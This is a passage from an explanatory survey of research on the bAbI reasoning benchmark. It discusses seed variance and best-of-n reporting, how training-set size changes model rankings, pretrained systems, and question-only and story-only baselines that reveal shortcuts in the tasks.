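The best DNC failed two tasks, but the average DNC failed more than half of them, and it got 9 percent of the questions wrong even on task 1, where the answer is in a single sentence. The DNC beats EntNet when their best seeds are compared, but EntNet's mean error is 7.0 points lower, a difference more than three times its standard error (about 2.1). Part of the gap between the best and average DNC may come from the network's settings rather than the seed. Graves and colleagues kept two settings, one with the lowest average error and one that produced the best single run, so the DNC's best and average errors on task 2 (0.4 and 39.2 percent) may come from different settings.

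The mean error over several training runs can be far from the error of any single run. On path finding, the DNC's error of 64.6 ± 37.4 percent would result if roughly a quarter of the runs had about 4 percent error and the rest had about 88. That split is an inference from the mean and the spread, but Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018) saw something similar in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, where some identical DNCs trained from different starting values learned the task and others did not.

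*Metalearned Neural Memory* (2019) reports each of its 12 runs separately. On task 16, 11 runs had an error of 1 percent or less, and the other had 49.2 percent. The average error, 4.63 percent, would count as a pass, although no run had an error close to it. "Passed in 11 of 12 runs" describes the result better than either the average or the best run.

The same design can look better or worse depending on whether best runs or averages are compared. *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (Rae, Hunt and colleagues, 2016) reports 15 training runs of their own DNCs. Their best run had a mean error of 5.2 percent and four failures, worse than the 3.8 percent and two failures of Graves and colleagues' best. Their average was better, at 12.8 percent error and 8.2 failures against 16.7 percent and 11.2. They called comparing best results over only 15 runs "noisy"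 and published the averages next to them. The averages seem easier to reproduce. *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness* (2019) reports a rerun of the DNC with a mean error of 16.9 ± 5.2 percent, almost the same as Graves and colleagues' 16.7 percent.

### What "best of ten" can and cannot show

Suppose a model learns a task in only 30 percent of its training runs. The chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds is

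1 − (1 − 0.3)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

so a researcher who reports the best of ten will report a pass about 97 percent of the time. This assumes that the runs are independent and that the validation questions pick out a successful run, which is easy when the failures are at 50 percent error. The effect is much larger over 20 tasks. If each task had the same 30 percent success rate, a separate best of ten for every task would pass all 20 about 56 percent of the time. A single run per task would do so about 3 times in 100 billion.

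| Success rate of a single run | Best of 5 passes | Best of 10 passes | Best of 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | practically always |

Reporting the best of ten runs is defensible because one successful run shows that the architecture can represent a solution and that training can find it. For a paper proposing a new kind of memory, that may be the main question. Someone who only wants a working network can also train ten and keep the best. The reported score is fair as long as the choice is based on training or validation questions. Choosing by test score would count luck in the test sample as skill. For example, if ten networks each had a true accuracy of 94 percent and made unrelated mistakes, at least one would pass about 65 percent of the time.

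Reporting only the best run hides how reliably a model learns, and therefore how many runs it needs to pass. A model that succeeds in 30 percent of runs needs more than three attempts on average. The number of attempts also affects comparisons between models. *RelNet* (Bansal, Neelakantan and McCallum, 2017) compares the best of five runs of its model with EntNet's published best of ten, a difference that the two columns of results don't show. This put the RelNet model at a disadvantage, but it still had the lower mean error (0.3 percent against 0.5).

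Franke and colleagues' results are the strongest argument for reporting averages over several runs. In the original DNC, the part of the network that reads the words also had a direct connection to the output, and in failed runs the memory had almost no influence on the answers. Franke and colleagues randomly switched off parts of that connection during training so that the network had to use its memory. They also normalised the signals and had the network read the text in both directions. Together, these changes cut the mean error from 16.7 to 3.2 percent and its standard deviation from 7.6 to 0.5, while the best run's error fell only from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. Comparing only the best runs would have shown a modest improvement, but not that the network now learned reliably.

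### Why runs get stuck on task 16

In many models, failures on task 16 cluster around 50 percent error. Guessing among the task's four colours would give 75 percent error, so these networks have learned something, but not the intended reasoning.

Franke and colleagues identified a possible shortcut. In one of their examples, Lily and Bernhard are both frogs and Bernhard is yellow, so Lily should be yellow too. But three of the four colour statements in that story also contain "yellow", so a network that picks the most common colour gets the right answer without using the animals' species. They counted how often this works in the 9,000 training questions left after they set some aside for validation.

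| Situation in the story | Questions | Chance that counting gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The right colour is the most frequent | 3,449 | 100% |
| The right colour ties with another | 1,370 | 50% |
| The right colour appears only once | 4,181 | 25% |

Together these give (3,449 + 685 + 1,045) / 9,000, or about 57.5 percent accuracy, which is an error of about 42.5 percent. The stuck networks have errors between about 45 and 55 percent, slightly worse than perfect counting, which is consistent with a network that counts imperfectly. Franke and colleagues call this a "strong local optimum". Training makes small adjustments that each reduce the error. Once the network counts colours, a small step towards matching animals may make its answers worse before it makes them better, so the network keeps counting.

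To test the explanation, they rewrote the task 16 training stories so that every colour and animal in a story was different, which makes counting useless. They trained the network on these stories and the other 19 tasks, then continued on the original data. Its average error on task 16 fell from 52.6 percent to 0.0, so the architecture had been able to represent the solution all along. None of the versions they trained without the rewritten stories had learned it, and their average errors of around 52 percent varied by less than two points from run to run. When a paper reports the best of ten runs, a success therefore proves that the network can do the task, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't.

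Sukhbaatar and colleagues had found another remedy in 2015, a year before the DNC paper. They removed the softmax step from each memory lookup at the start of training, which made most of the network linear, and put it back when the validation score stopped improving. With 1,000 training questions, this "linear start" reduced the task 16 error from 52.1 to 1.6 percent. It did not always work, as their larger network, trained on 10,000 questions, still had 51.8 percent error on the same task.

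More seeds don't always help either. *A Framework for Inference Inspired by Human Memory Mechanisms* (2023) lists ten runs of one model, all with between 45 and 51 percent error on task 16 and an average below 1 percent on the other tasks it lists. Ten failures out of ten mean that the true success rate is probably below 26 percent, since a model with a higher rate would fail ten times in a row less than 5 percent of the time. Flawed questions can't explain these results. *Multi-layer Relation Networks* (2018) reports that about 6 percent of the task 16 questions have more than one defensible answer, which is far too few to produce 50 percent error, and several systems have got below 1 percent error on the task.

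Even with ten attempts, it can be hard to say why a model failed. Dou and Principe (2023), in *Universal Recurrent Event Memories for Streaming Data*, reported the best of ten runs for their small memory network. Its error on task 16 was 48.5 percent when trained on that task alone and 0.6 percent when trained on all tasks together. On path finding, joint training instead raised the error from 4.7 to 87.3 percent. They found the pattern hard to interpret and suspected insufficient training. With only the best runs published, a reader can't tell whether the training mode or the random seeds caused these differences.

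### Seeds, test size and statistical power

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference, meaning that it rejects the hypothesis of no difference when a difference exists. *NLPStatTest* (2020), which describes a toolkit for comparing language systems, reports that researchers in natural language processing rarely calculate power, although psychologists and people who run clinical trials do so routinely.

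*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) argues that underpowered experiments are widespread in the field. When power is low, researchers miss many real improvements, and the ones that do reach statistical significance look larger than they are, because only a lucky result could reach it. If journals and conferences publish only significant results, the published record is distorted.

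When two networks with true accuracies of 94 and 96 percent on bAbI each answer 1,000 questions and make unrelated mistakes, a test at the usual 5 percent significance level detects the difference only about 54 percent of the time. Raising that to the customary 80 percent takes about 1,900 questions per network. Fewer are enough if the networks answer the same questions and tend to make the same mistakes, because a paired test can ignore the questions on which they agree.

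Adding test questions measures one trained network more precisely, but doesn't show how a network trained from another seed would perform, so comparing two designs requires several runs of each. Few papers in this literature use enough runs to estimate a success rate reliably. A model that passes in all of five runs could still have a true success rate as low as 55 percent, because a model with that rate would pass all five about 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). By the same calculation, the lower limit is 74 percent after ten passes out of ten and 86 percent after 20 out of 20.

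Reporting on bAbI has improved unevenly. *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products* (2018) reports both best and average results for networks trained one task at a time, with no failed tasks at best and 0.4 ± 0.55 on average. *A Brain-inspired Memory Transformation based Differentiable Neural Computer for Reasoning-based Question Answering* (2023) reports averages with their spread, including 1.0 ± 0.0 failed tasks, but Dou and Principe published only their best runs that same year. The easiest improvement would be to state how many runs were attempted, how many passed each task, and the size of the test. Readers could then estimate the chance that the next run would pass, and see whether a failed network narrowly missed the pass mark or was stuck at 50 percent.

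## How does the number of training examples change the verdict?

The bAbI test limited training to 1,000 questions per task from the start. Weston and colleagues asked future researchers to reduce both the supervision a system needs and the number of examples it needs to learn a new task, "to move closer to the task transfer capabilities of humans". By that standard, if two systems reach the same score, one that needs 1,000 questions is better than one that needs 10,000. In 2015 they knew of no general method that solved the tasks from 1,000 questions without marked supporting facts.

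Anyone whose system fails can generate more training data and try again, which undermines the aim of learning from few examples. The standard sizes became 1,000 training questions per task (the 1k setting) and 10,000 (the 10k setting), though many researchers set aside a tenth of these for validation. Many systems fail a task in the 1k setting and pass it in the 10k setting, and the choice of setting can also change which of two systems looks better.

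### Examples needed per task

Weston and colleagues reported the smallest training set their best memory network needed to reach at least 95 percent accuracy on each task. This network was trained with the supporting facts marked.

| Training questions needed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 100 | Basic deduction, basic induction |
| 250 | Single supporting fact, basic coreference, conjunction, compound coreference, agent's motivations |
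| 500 | Two supporting facts, three supporting facts, two-argument relations, yes/no questions, simple negation, time reasoning |
| 1,000 | Three-argument relations, indefinite knowledge, size reasoning |
| 5,000 | Lists and sets |
| 10,000 | Counting |
| More than 10,000, if any number is enough | Positional reasoning, path finding |

Of the 16 tasks that the network passed with 1,000 questions or fewer, 13 needed at most 500. The original column shows "FAIL" for the last four tasks in the table, but the network learned two of them, lists and counting, once it had more data. It still failed positional reasoning and path finding with 10,000 questions. Weston and colleagues thought the network could learn counting because it only had to add the times someone picks up an object and subtract the times they drop one.

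The numbers are rough because the researchers seem to have tried only a few sizes, so "500" probably means somewhere between 250 and 500. The column is still more informative than a verdict at one fixed size, because it shows how far each task was from a pass. The later papers discussed below report only the two standard sizes.

### Two networks that change places

The comparison between the Recurrent Entity Network (EntNet) and the end-to-end memory network is the clearest case of a ranking that depends on training-set size. With 10,000 training questions, EntNet fails no tasks and the memory network fails three. With 1,000, EntNet fails 15 tasks and the memory network fails 11. Henaff and colleagues report the first comparison in the main part of their paper and the second in the appendix.

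| Task | Memory network, 1k | EntNet, 1k | Memory network, 10k | EntNet, 10k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, two supporting facts | 8.3 | 56.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 5, three-argument relations | 13.1 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 14, time reasoning | 1.7 | 62.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 15, basic deduction | 0 | 57.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 16, basic induction | 1.3 | 53.2 | 51.8 | 0.2 |
| 17, positional reasoning | 51.0 | 46.4 | 18.6 | 0.5 |
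| 19, path finding | 82.8 | 90.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Mean error, all tasks | 13.9 | 29.6 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| Failed tasks | 11 | 15 | 3 | 0 |

All figures except those in the last row are error rates in percent. With 1,000 training questions, EntNet has a lower error than the memory network on only four of the 20 tasks, and the difference turns a fail into a pass only on three-argument relations. EntNet gets more than half the questions wrong on time reasoning and basic deduction, where the memory network is nearly perfect.

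The two memory network columns describe different networks. For the 10k result, Sukhbaatar and colleagues built a larger version, with vectors of 100 numbers instead of 20 and an added nonlinearity after each hop. When they trained the smaller design from the 1k column on 10,000 questions, it failed four tasks, with a mean error of 6.6 percent. The larger network passed two of those, the three-supporting-facts and path-finding tasks, but failed basic induction, which the smaller one had passed. The ranking reverses with either version.

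Henaff and colleagues acknowledged that most recent work had concentrated on the 10k setting and that solving the tasks with 1,000 examples "remains an open problem", including for their own model. But their abstract mentions only the 10k result. A reader who chose EntNet because of the abstract and trained it on a problem with 1,000 examples would probably have done better with the older network.

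### How the entity network reads a story

The memory network stores every sentence and searches them when a question arrives. EntNet instead has a fixed number of memory slots (20 in the bAbI experiments) and updates them after each sentence, so that by the end of the story they should hold the current state of the world.

Each slot j has two vectors. The key wⱼ stays the same while the network reads and acts as the slot's label. The content hⱼ changes. When a sentence arrives, the network turns it into a vector s and calculates a gate for every slot:

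gⱼ = σ(s · hⱼ + s · wⱼ)

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gate near 1 lets the sentence change the slot, and a gate near 0 leaves the slot almost as it was. The network then works out a candidate for the new content and adds it in proportion to the gate:

candidateⱼ = φ(U hⱼ + V wⱼ + W s)

hⱼ ← hⱼ + gⱼ × candidateⱼ

Here U, V and W are tables of learned numbers that all the slots share, and φ is a simple function that may or may not be linear. Finally, the network rescales hⱼ to length 1. This makes it forget, because when the length is fixed, adding new information shrinks what was stored before.

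Henaff and colleagues explain the two parts of the gate with a two-sentence story, "Mary picked up the ball" and "Mary went to the garden". Suppose one slot has a key for Mary and another has a key for the ball. The first sentence mentions both, so the key term s · wⱼ opens both gates, and the ball's slot records that Mary has the ball. The second sentence doesn't mention the ball, but the ball's slot now contains information about Mary, so the content term s · hⱼ opens its gate and the network can write "garden" there. Because the network combined the two facts while reading, a later question about the ball needs only one lookup.

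The network could work this way, but nothing in training forces it to. To check whether it does, Henaff and colleagues trained a version on task 2 with the vectors of particular words as its keys, and looked at which word each slot's content most resembled at the end of a story. The slots for the milk and the football were correctly closest to "garden" and "hallway", and each of the four people's slots was closest to the room that person was in. The slots for the rooms held nothing useful, probably because task 2 never asks who is in a room.

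### Why 1,000 examples might not be enough for it

Henaff and colleagues report the reversal without testing its cause. One likely explanation is that EntNet reads the story before it sees the question. It has to learn to track every person and object, including those irrelevant to the question, and its only feedback is whether the final answer was right. The memory network already has the question when it searches the stored sentences, so it can ignore most of them from the beginning.

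Madotto and Attardi (2017), in *Question Dependent Recurrent Entity Network for Question Answering*, added a third term to the gate, s · q, where s is the sentence vector and q is the question vector, so that sentences resembling the question change a memory slot more. With 1,000 training examples, their network failed eight tasks, compared with 15 for the original Recurrent Entity Network, and mean error fell from 29.6 to 18.6 percent. Error fell from 22.3 to 0.7 percent on counting and from 57.8 to 0.3 percent on basic deduction, but it rose from 56.4 to 67.6 percent on two supporting facts. The memory network's mean error was still lower, at 13.9 percent. Madotto and Attardi also changed the activation function and added a penalty on large parameters, so the question term may account for only part of the improvement. They chose the settings for each task separately, using only 100 validation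 questions, although Weston and colleagues had asked for one model without tuning for individual tasks.

Size is another plausible reason. If EntNet kept its usual width of 100 in the 1k runs, then U, V, W and a similar table at the output hold 40,000 learned numbers in total. The whole memory network in the 1k column has about 18,000, calculated from its published dimensions. A network with more learned numbers can fit more complicated patterns, but it can also fit chance patterns in a small training set, which is called overfitting.

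Evidence from a different model supports the size explanation. The Query-Reduction Network of Seo, Min and colleagues, described in *Query-Reduction Networks for Question Answering* (2016), rewrites the question as it reads. After "Sandra got the apple there", the question "Where is the apple?" becomes something like "Where is Sandra?". With 1,000 examples, a two-layer network failed seven of the 20 tasks, a three-layer network failed five and a six-layer network failed 13. With 10,000 examples, the best version had six layers and vectors four times as long, and it failed none. The same design failed all 20 tasks with 1,000 examples, but in that test one network learned all the tasks together, so the comparison isn't exact. The researchers attributed the deep networks' problems with 1,000 examples to difficult training, and those of a version with more elaborate gates to overfitting or to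 training that got stuck.

Seo and colleagues also trained each network ten times in the 1k setting and 50 times in the 10k setting, keeping the run with the lowest validation error. There were therefore five times as many chances of finding a good seed in the 10k setting.

The better way to train a single model can also change with the number of examples. In Sukhbaatar and colleagues' experiments with 1,000 questions per task, training one memory network on all 20 tasks together gave a lower mean error than training 20 separate networks (12.4 against 13.9 percent). With 10,000 questions per task, separate training had the lower mean error (6.6 against 7.5 percent) and failed four tasks, while joint training failed six. This may be because the tasks share words and kinds of sentence, so each one serves as extra data for the others, which stops mattering when every task has plenty of its own.

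### Exchanging examples for marked sentences

The LSTM, which learns only from questions and answers, failed all 20 tasks with 1,000 training examples and 16 with 10,000. Its mean error fell from 51.3 to 36.4 percent. The extra data helped most on single supporting fact (50.0 to 0.0 percent error), size reasoning (48.0 to 6.8) and two-argument relations (39.0 to 0.2). But the error on two supporting facts rose slightly, from 80.0 to 81.9 percent, so a lack of data was not the main obstacle there.

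Marked supporting facts helped much more than extra questions. Sukhbaatar and colleagues' results allow a fairly direct estimate of the exchange rate:

| Network | Supporting facts marked | Training questions per task | Mean error (%) | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best memory network of 2015 | Yes | 1,000 | 6.7 | 4 |
| End-to-end memory network | No | 10,000 | 6.6 | 4 |
| Best memory network of 2015 | Yes | 10,000 | 3.2 | 2 |
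| Version that guesses relevant sentences from shared words | No | 1,000 | 40.2 | 18 |
| The same | No | 10,000 | 39.2 | 17 |

The first two rows are almost identical, which suggests that the marks helped about as much as ten times as many questions would. This is only a rough estimate because the networks also differ in design. Both networks fail positional reasoning and path finding, but the network with marks also fails counting and lists, while the one without them also fails three supporting facts and size reasoning. Marks help a network find the relevant sentences, but they do little for tasks such as counting, where the difficulty comes after that.

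The last two rows show that more training data does not always help. The network that predicts which sentences matter gained almost nothing from ten times the data, because its predictions were wrong in the same way however many questions it was trained on.

Basic induction is the most extreme case. The network trained with marked facts learned it from 100 questions, yet many networks trained without them still get about half the questions wrong after 10,000. A program that generates stories can mark the facts as easily as it can write more questions, so for bAbI itself it hardly matters how many extra questions make up for missing marks. It matters for text that people have to annotate, where someone must decide whether to pay for more questions or for marking the sentences that support the answers to existing ones.

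### The best results with 1,000 examples

Progress in the 1k setting was slower than in the 10k setting. The end-to-end memory network failed ten or eleven tasks in 2015, depending on the version, and Seo and colleagues' later model failed five or seven. The version of their model with five failures had the higher mean error, 11.3 percent against 9.9 percent, so failure count and mean error disagree here too, as described earlier.

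*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) reports three failures in the 1k setting, which seems to be the fewest for any network that learns only from the questions and answers. A Transformer is the type of network behind today's language models. It passes a text through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own parameters, and in each layer every position gathers information from all the others. The Universal Transformer instead applies one layer repeatedly, and in its best version the network sets the number of passes for each sentence. That version averaged 2.3 passes on tasks with one supporting fact, 3.1 on those with two and 3.8 on those with three.

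| System | Failed, 1k | Mean error, 1k (%) | Failed, 10k | Mean error, 10k (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 20 | 51.3 | 16 | 36.4 |
| DMN+ | 16 | 33.2 | 1 | 2.8 |
| EntNet | 15 | 29.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| End-to-end memory network, smaller version | 11 | 13.9 | 4 | 6.6 |
| Query-Reduction Network, two layers | 7 | 9.9 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Universal Transformer, variable passes | 3 | 4.55 | 0 | 0.21 |

DMN+ is a second example of a reversal, since it beats the memory network with 10,000 training examples but loses to it with 1,000. DMN+ uses the question when it searches the story, so its loss also weakens the idea that seeing the question early is enough. However, the 1,000-example figures come from someone else's reimplementation, because the original paper reports only 10,000-example results.

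Taking the best of ten runs on each task, the Universal Transformer failed three tasks, which were positional reasoning (32.0 percent error), path finding (47.1 percent) and, narrowly, basic induction (5.8 percent). Averaged over the ten runs, its error on the three-supporting-facts task was 9.1 percent instead of 3.7, which would make a fourth failure. When one network learned all 20 tasks together, the best run failed five.

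The ordinary Transformer did badly at both sizes, and Dehghani and colleagues say that it overfitted whatever settings they tried. It failed ten tasks with 10,000 examples per task. The five failures their table lists for 1,000 examples look like a misprint, because the mean error listed beside them is 21.8 percent, which would require an average error above 70 percent on those five tasks. The Universal Transformer may do better because it reuses one layer and so has fewer parameters to learn from few examples, although it also takes each sentence as a single vector, as EntNet does.

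Later research mostly used the larger training set. *PonderNet* (2021) describes another Transformer that chooses how many steps to take, trained on all tasks together with 10,000 examples each. Both it and the Universal Transformer solved all 20 tasks, so the paper compared how much computation they used, which was 1,658 steps for PonderNet and 10,161 for the Universal Transformer. *A Framework for Inference Inspired by Human Memory Mechanisms* (2023) also used 10,000 questions per task and went through the training data 200 times. The 10k setting can't rank systems by failed tasks once several of them fail none, but in the 1k setting positional reasoning and path finding were still far from solved.

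### When data costs nothing

If the generator can supply any number of examples, a pass shows that a network can learn the task, but not how quickly. That can still be useful, because a network that fails with 10,000 examples, as the 2015 memory network did on path finding, may have a design that cannot represent the solution or may simply need more examples. Training it on more data helps to distinguish the two.

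But more training data can also make the test easier, because the world of the stories is so small. In task 4, 13.3 percent of the distinct test items that Smerity counted also appeared among the 1,000 training questions. If every possible item were equally likely, that overlap would mean about 7,000 possible items in all:

1 − e^(−1,000/7,000) ≈ 0.133

and 1 − e^(−10,000/7,000) ≈ 0.76

With 10,000 training questions, about three quarters of the test items in task 4 would already have appeared in training. This is a projection, not a count from the larger files, and task 4 is one of the tasks with a lot of repetition. Still, a network could get most of the way to the 95 percent pass mark on this task by remembering answers, without learning anything about directions.

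Which examples the generator produces can matter more than how many. Most networks trained on ten thousand ordinary stories still failed basic induction, but the one Franke and colleagues trained on stories rewritten so that counting colours didn't help passed. Across all 20 tasks, the number of failed tasks fell from an average of 1.4 per run to 0 in every run.

A generator can also produce test stories that differ from the training stories in a controlled way. Henaff and colleagues placed two agents on a 10-by-10 grid, described their turns and moves one at a time, and asked where each agent ended up. They trained EntNet on stories of up to 20 steps and tested it on longer ones. It made no errors up to 40 steps, 1 percent at 50, 5 percent at 70 and 8 percent at 80. Testing it on more stories of up to 20 steps could not have shown where it starts to make errors.

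### What 1,000 examples mean for a pretrained model

All the networks so far started with random parameters and learned the English that bAbI uses from the task itself. Pretraining means training a model on a large body of general text before it is trained or tested on the task. A pretrained model has already learned that "grabbed" and "picked up" are similar and that "he" refers to someone, so 1,000 examples no longer measure how much it had to learn.

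This doesn't mean that pretrained models need few examples. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, trained 20 systems, half of them pretrained, on the 11 bAbI tasks whose answers can be copied from the story. They used 900 or 9,000 training questions per task, which is what remains of the standard sizes after a tenth is set aside. Counting their published scores against the 95 percent mark gives these averages:

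| Systems | Tasks failed of 11, with 900 examples | Tasks failed of 11, with 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ten without pretraining | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Eight pretrained (versions of BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) | 4.5 | 0 |
| Two pretrained (versions of SpanBERT) | 10 | 8 |

With 900 examples, pretraining gave no advantage on average. The largest ALBERT, a pretrained system, passed all 11 tasks, with 99 percent on three-argument relations and 100 percent on the rest. But four of the other seven systems in its row failed six or seven tasks, while no system without pretraining failed more than six. With 9,000 examples, all eight systems in the middle row passed every task, while all ten systems without pretraining stayed between 50 and 57 percent on basic induction. So pretraining did affect what the systems could learn, but the benefit took more than 900 examples to show. Perhaps a large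 pretrained model needs some data just to adapt to an unfamiliar format.

Two details of the experiment limit these conclusions. The scores with 900 examples come from only 100 questions per task, so a score of 95 could easily have been 92 or 98. Liu and colleagues took their main training settings from SQuAD, a test built on Wikipedia articles, and added five random alternatives. This choice of settings may explain why SpanBERT failed even the simplest task with 9,000 examples.

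*How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2019) gives some evidence about what the examples teach. The researchers trained BERT, one of the first pretrained Transformers to do much better than older systems on many language tests, on three question-answering datasets, including bAbI. They then trained small classifiers to read particular information from the network's internal vectors, such as whether two phrases refer to the same person. These classifiers did about as well on BERT before the question-answering training as after it. BERT therefore seems to have learned coreference, the skill that bAbI tasks 11 and 13 are named for, from general text. However, the method shows only that the information is present, not that BERT uses it to answer.

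Yang and colleagues' system, which joins GPT-3 to a logic program, was not trained on bAbI; GPT-3 was only given a few sample translations to follow. The system averaged 99.99 percent, whereas the Query-Reduction Network got about 90 percent after 1,000 examples per task. These scores don't measure the same ability, because GPT-3 had learned English elsewhere and the program already contained the rules for reasoning about places and objects. Weston and colleagues had anticipated systems with hand-written rules, and said that such systems miss the purpose of the tasks because they do not learn to solve them.

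*Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) combines Llama 3.3, a pretrained language model with 70 billion parameters, with a program that learns logical rules from 1,000 training examples per task. It reports time, size and positional reasoning as solved, with a note that recursion was removed from the learned rules for positional reasoning. The number of examples is the same as in 2015, but it now covers only the rule learner's training data and excludes the text Llama was pretrained on.

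Weston and colleagues' release includes a version of the tasks with shuffled English words, which helps separate the two kinds of knowledge. If a pretrained model reached 95 percent on two supporting facts after 100 examples in ordinary English but needed 2,000 when "Mary" and "garden" became unrelated words, the 1,900 extra examples would be a rough measure of how much its pretraining had helped.

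## Can a system pass without the reasoning the task is named for?

A system trained on more examples learns whatever regularities the generator puts into its stories, including unintended ones. Some of these allow shortcuts, which give right answers without the reasoning the task is supposed to test. On the basic induction task, counting colours is a shortcut that works on only about half the questions, so networks that rely on it fail. A system with a shortcut that worked on 95 percent of the questions would pass, and nobody could tell from the score alone that it had used one.

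### Taking away the question or the story

One way to look for shortcuts is to withhold part of the input and measure the remaining accuracy. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, did this for bAbI and four reading tests made from natural text. On bAbI they used a key-value memory network, a variant of the end-to-end memory network that also makes three hops. The story-only version gave each story a random question but kept the original answer. The question-only version kept each question with its answer and randomised the story. The network design stayed the same throughout. The figures are accuracies in percent.

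| Task | Question and story | Question only | Story only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, single supporting fact | 100 | 18 | 53 |
| 2, two supporting facts | 100 | 17 | 86 |
| 3, three supporting facts | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| 4, two-argument relations | 100 | 22 | 59 |
| 5, three-argument relations | 99 | 34 | 31 |
| 6, yes/no questions | 100 | 50 | 48 |
| 7, counting | 94 | 48 | 85 |
| 8, lists and sets | 97 | 34 | 79 |
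| 9, simple negation | 99 | 64 | 63 |
| 10, indefinite knowledge | 98 | 44 | 47 |
| 11, basic coreference | 94 | 17 | 71 |
| 12, conjunction | 100 | 15 | 74 |
| 13, compound coreference | 94 | 18 | 94 |
| 14, time reasoning | 96 | 18 | 50 |
| 15, basic deduction | 100 | 34 | 64 |
| 16, basic induction | 48 | 26 | 47 |
| 17, positional reasoning | 57 | 48 | 48 |
| 18, size reasoning | 93 | 91 | 53 |
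| 19, path finding | 30 | 10 | 21 |
| 20, agent's motivations | 100 | 70 | 100 |

Given both the story and the question, the network passes 12 tasks at the 95 percent mark. Given only the story, it passes one, agent's motivations, and given only the question, it passes none. Kaushik and Lipton stressed that the story-only network got more than half the questions right on 14 tasks. But half is far below the 95 percent mark, and the network's 53 percent on size reasoning is close to chance.

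Kaushik and Lipton also list tasks 3, 13, 16 and 20 as ones where a network given only the story matches the full network, which also sees the question. But the full network does badly on tasks 3 and 16. On task 3 (three supporting facts) it scored 39 percent, while the story-only network scored 60. Extra information should not make a network worse, so something probably went wrong in training, and the result doesn't show that task 3 is easy. On task 16 (basic induction) both networks scored just under 50 percent, which is about what networks get by counting colours, a method that doesn't require the question.

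### Why a network can do without an input

The clearest shortcut is in size reasoning, where accuracy was 91 percent with the question alone and 93 percent with the full input. A network that never sees the story can only score that high if the same pair of objects nearly always gets the same answer. *Reasoning in Vector Space* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2015) includes a sample story in which four of the five questions are about the chocolate and the box, and the chocolate always fits in the box. A network that has memorised this doesn't need to connect "The chest is bigger than the chocolate" with "The chest fits inside the box".

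In the sample story for agent's motivations, each question comes straight after the sentence it concerns. "Sumit is bored" is followed by "Where will Sumit go?" (garden), and "Yann picked up the apple there" is followed by "Why did Yann get the apple?" (hungry). The sentence before each question determines both the question and the answer, so the network can answer without seeing the question. It also doesn't need to find out who was hungry from earlier sentences, because the apple and the kitchen always go with hunger. Many of the questions can also be answered without the story. "Why did Yann go to the kitchen?" has only one possible answer in that world, which would explain the network's 70 percent from questions alone. This shortcut is close to what the task is for, since Weston and colleagues wanted systems to learn that hungry people might go to the kitchen.

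The compound coreference task has a cruder shortcut. In the sample story, Mary and Daniel go to the bathroom, "Then they journeyed to the hallway", and one question is where Daniel is. Both questions about the story concern someone who moved last, so the answer is the last place named. A network can learn to give that answer without working out who "they" are, which is the skill the task is named for. The story-only network, the full network and the LSTM of 2015 all got 94 percent, one point short of a pass, so all three may have relied on this shortcut.

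A network with high story-only accuracy may still have done the reasoning. In the sample story for two supporting facts, the football is the only object anyone handles, so the question must be where it is. A network that reads only the story can guess this question, but it still has to connect the football to Mary and Mary to the garden. The 86 percent on this task therefore shows that the question is usually redundant. Likewise, every question in the sample counting story is about Mary's belongings, and the network still has to count them. High question-only accuracy is stronger evidence that a network skipped the reasoning, because it can't reason about a story it hasn't read.

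A shortcut can also help a system to pass without being good enough on its own. Suppose a shortcut answers a proportion s of the questions correctly, and the system reasons correctly on a proportion r of the rest. Then

accuracy = s + (1 − s) × r

and a pass requires r ≥ (0.95 − s) / (1 − s). On size reasoning s is 0.91, so a system can pass by reasoning correctly on 44 percent of the questions that the shortcut misses. On three-argument relations, where neither input alone gives more than 34 percent, it has to get 92 percent of the remaining questions right. These are minimum values, since they assume that the system reasons only where the shortcut fails. A single pass mark of 95 percent thus demands very different amounts of reasoning from one task to the next.

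In 2015 the LSTM scored 48 percent on yes/no questions, 49 on counting, 64 on negation and 44 on indefinite knowledge. The question-only network scored nearly the same, with 50, 48, 64 and 44. Although the LSTM had the stories, it seems to have learned little from them on these four tasks beyond which answers are common.

Some tests built from natural text can also be answered about as well without the passage. The Children's Book Test removes a word from a sentence in a book, and the system must supply it given the 20 preceding sentences. When the missing word was a verb, Kaushik and Lipton's memory network got 55.7 percent from the incomplete sentence alone and 52.5 percent with the passage as well. For prepositions, the figures were 56.9 and 55.2. On SQuAD, a test built on Wikipedia articles, scores depended much more on having both the passage and the question. The full system scored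 79.1 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, against 14.8 with the passage alone and 4.0 with the question alone. Kaushik and Lipton asked researchers to publish such baselines with every new dataset and model. They suspected that researchers have an incentive to omit them, since a dataset paper may be easier to publish without an unflattering baseline.

### Building the reasoning in by hand

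Lee and colleagues instead wrote the reasoning for bAbI themselves and checked how much of it the tasks required. Their system represents every person, object and place as a vector of length 1, chosen so that different vectors are nearly at right angles. The inner product of a vector with itself is then 1, and with any other vector it is close to 0.

A sentence becomes a statement that one thing belongs to another. "Mary got the football there" means that the football belongs to Mary, and "Mary travelled to the garden" means that Mary belongs to the garden. The system stores each statement as a matrix, the outer product of the two vectors. If f, m and g are the vectors for football, Mary and garden, the statements are f mᵀ and m gᵀ, where the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying the two matrices gives the inference:

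(f mᵀ)(m gᵀ) = f (mᵀm) gᵀ = f gᵀ

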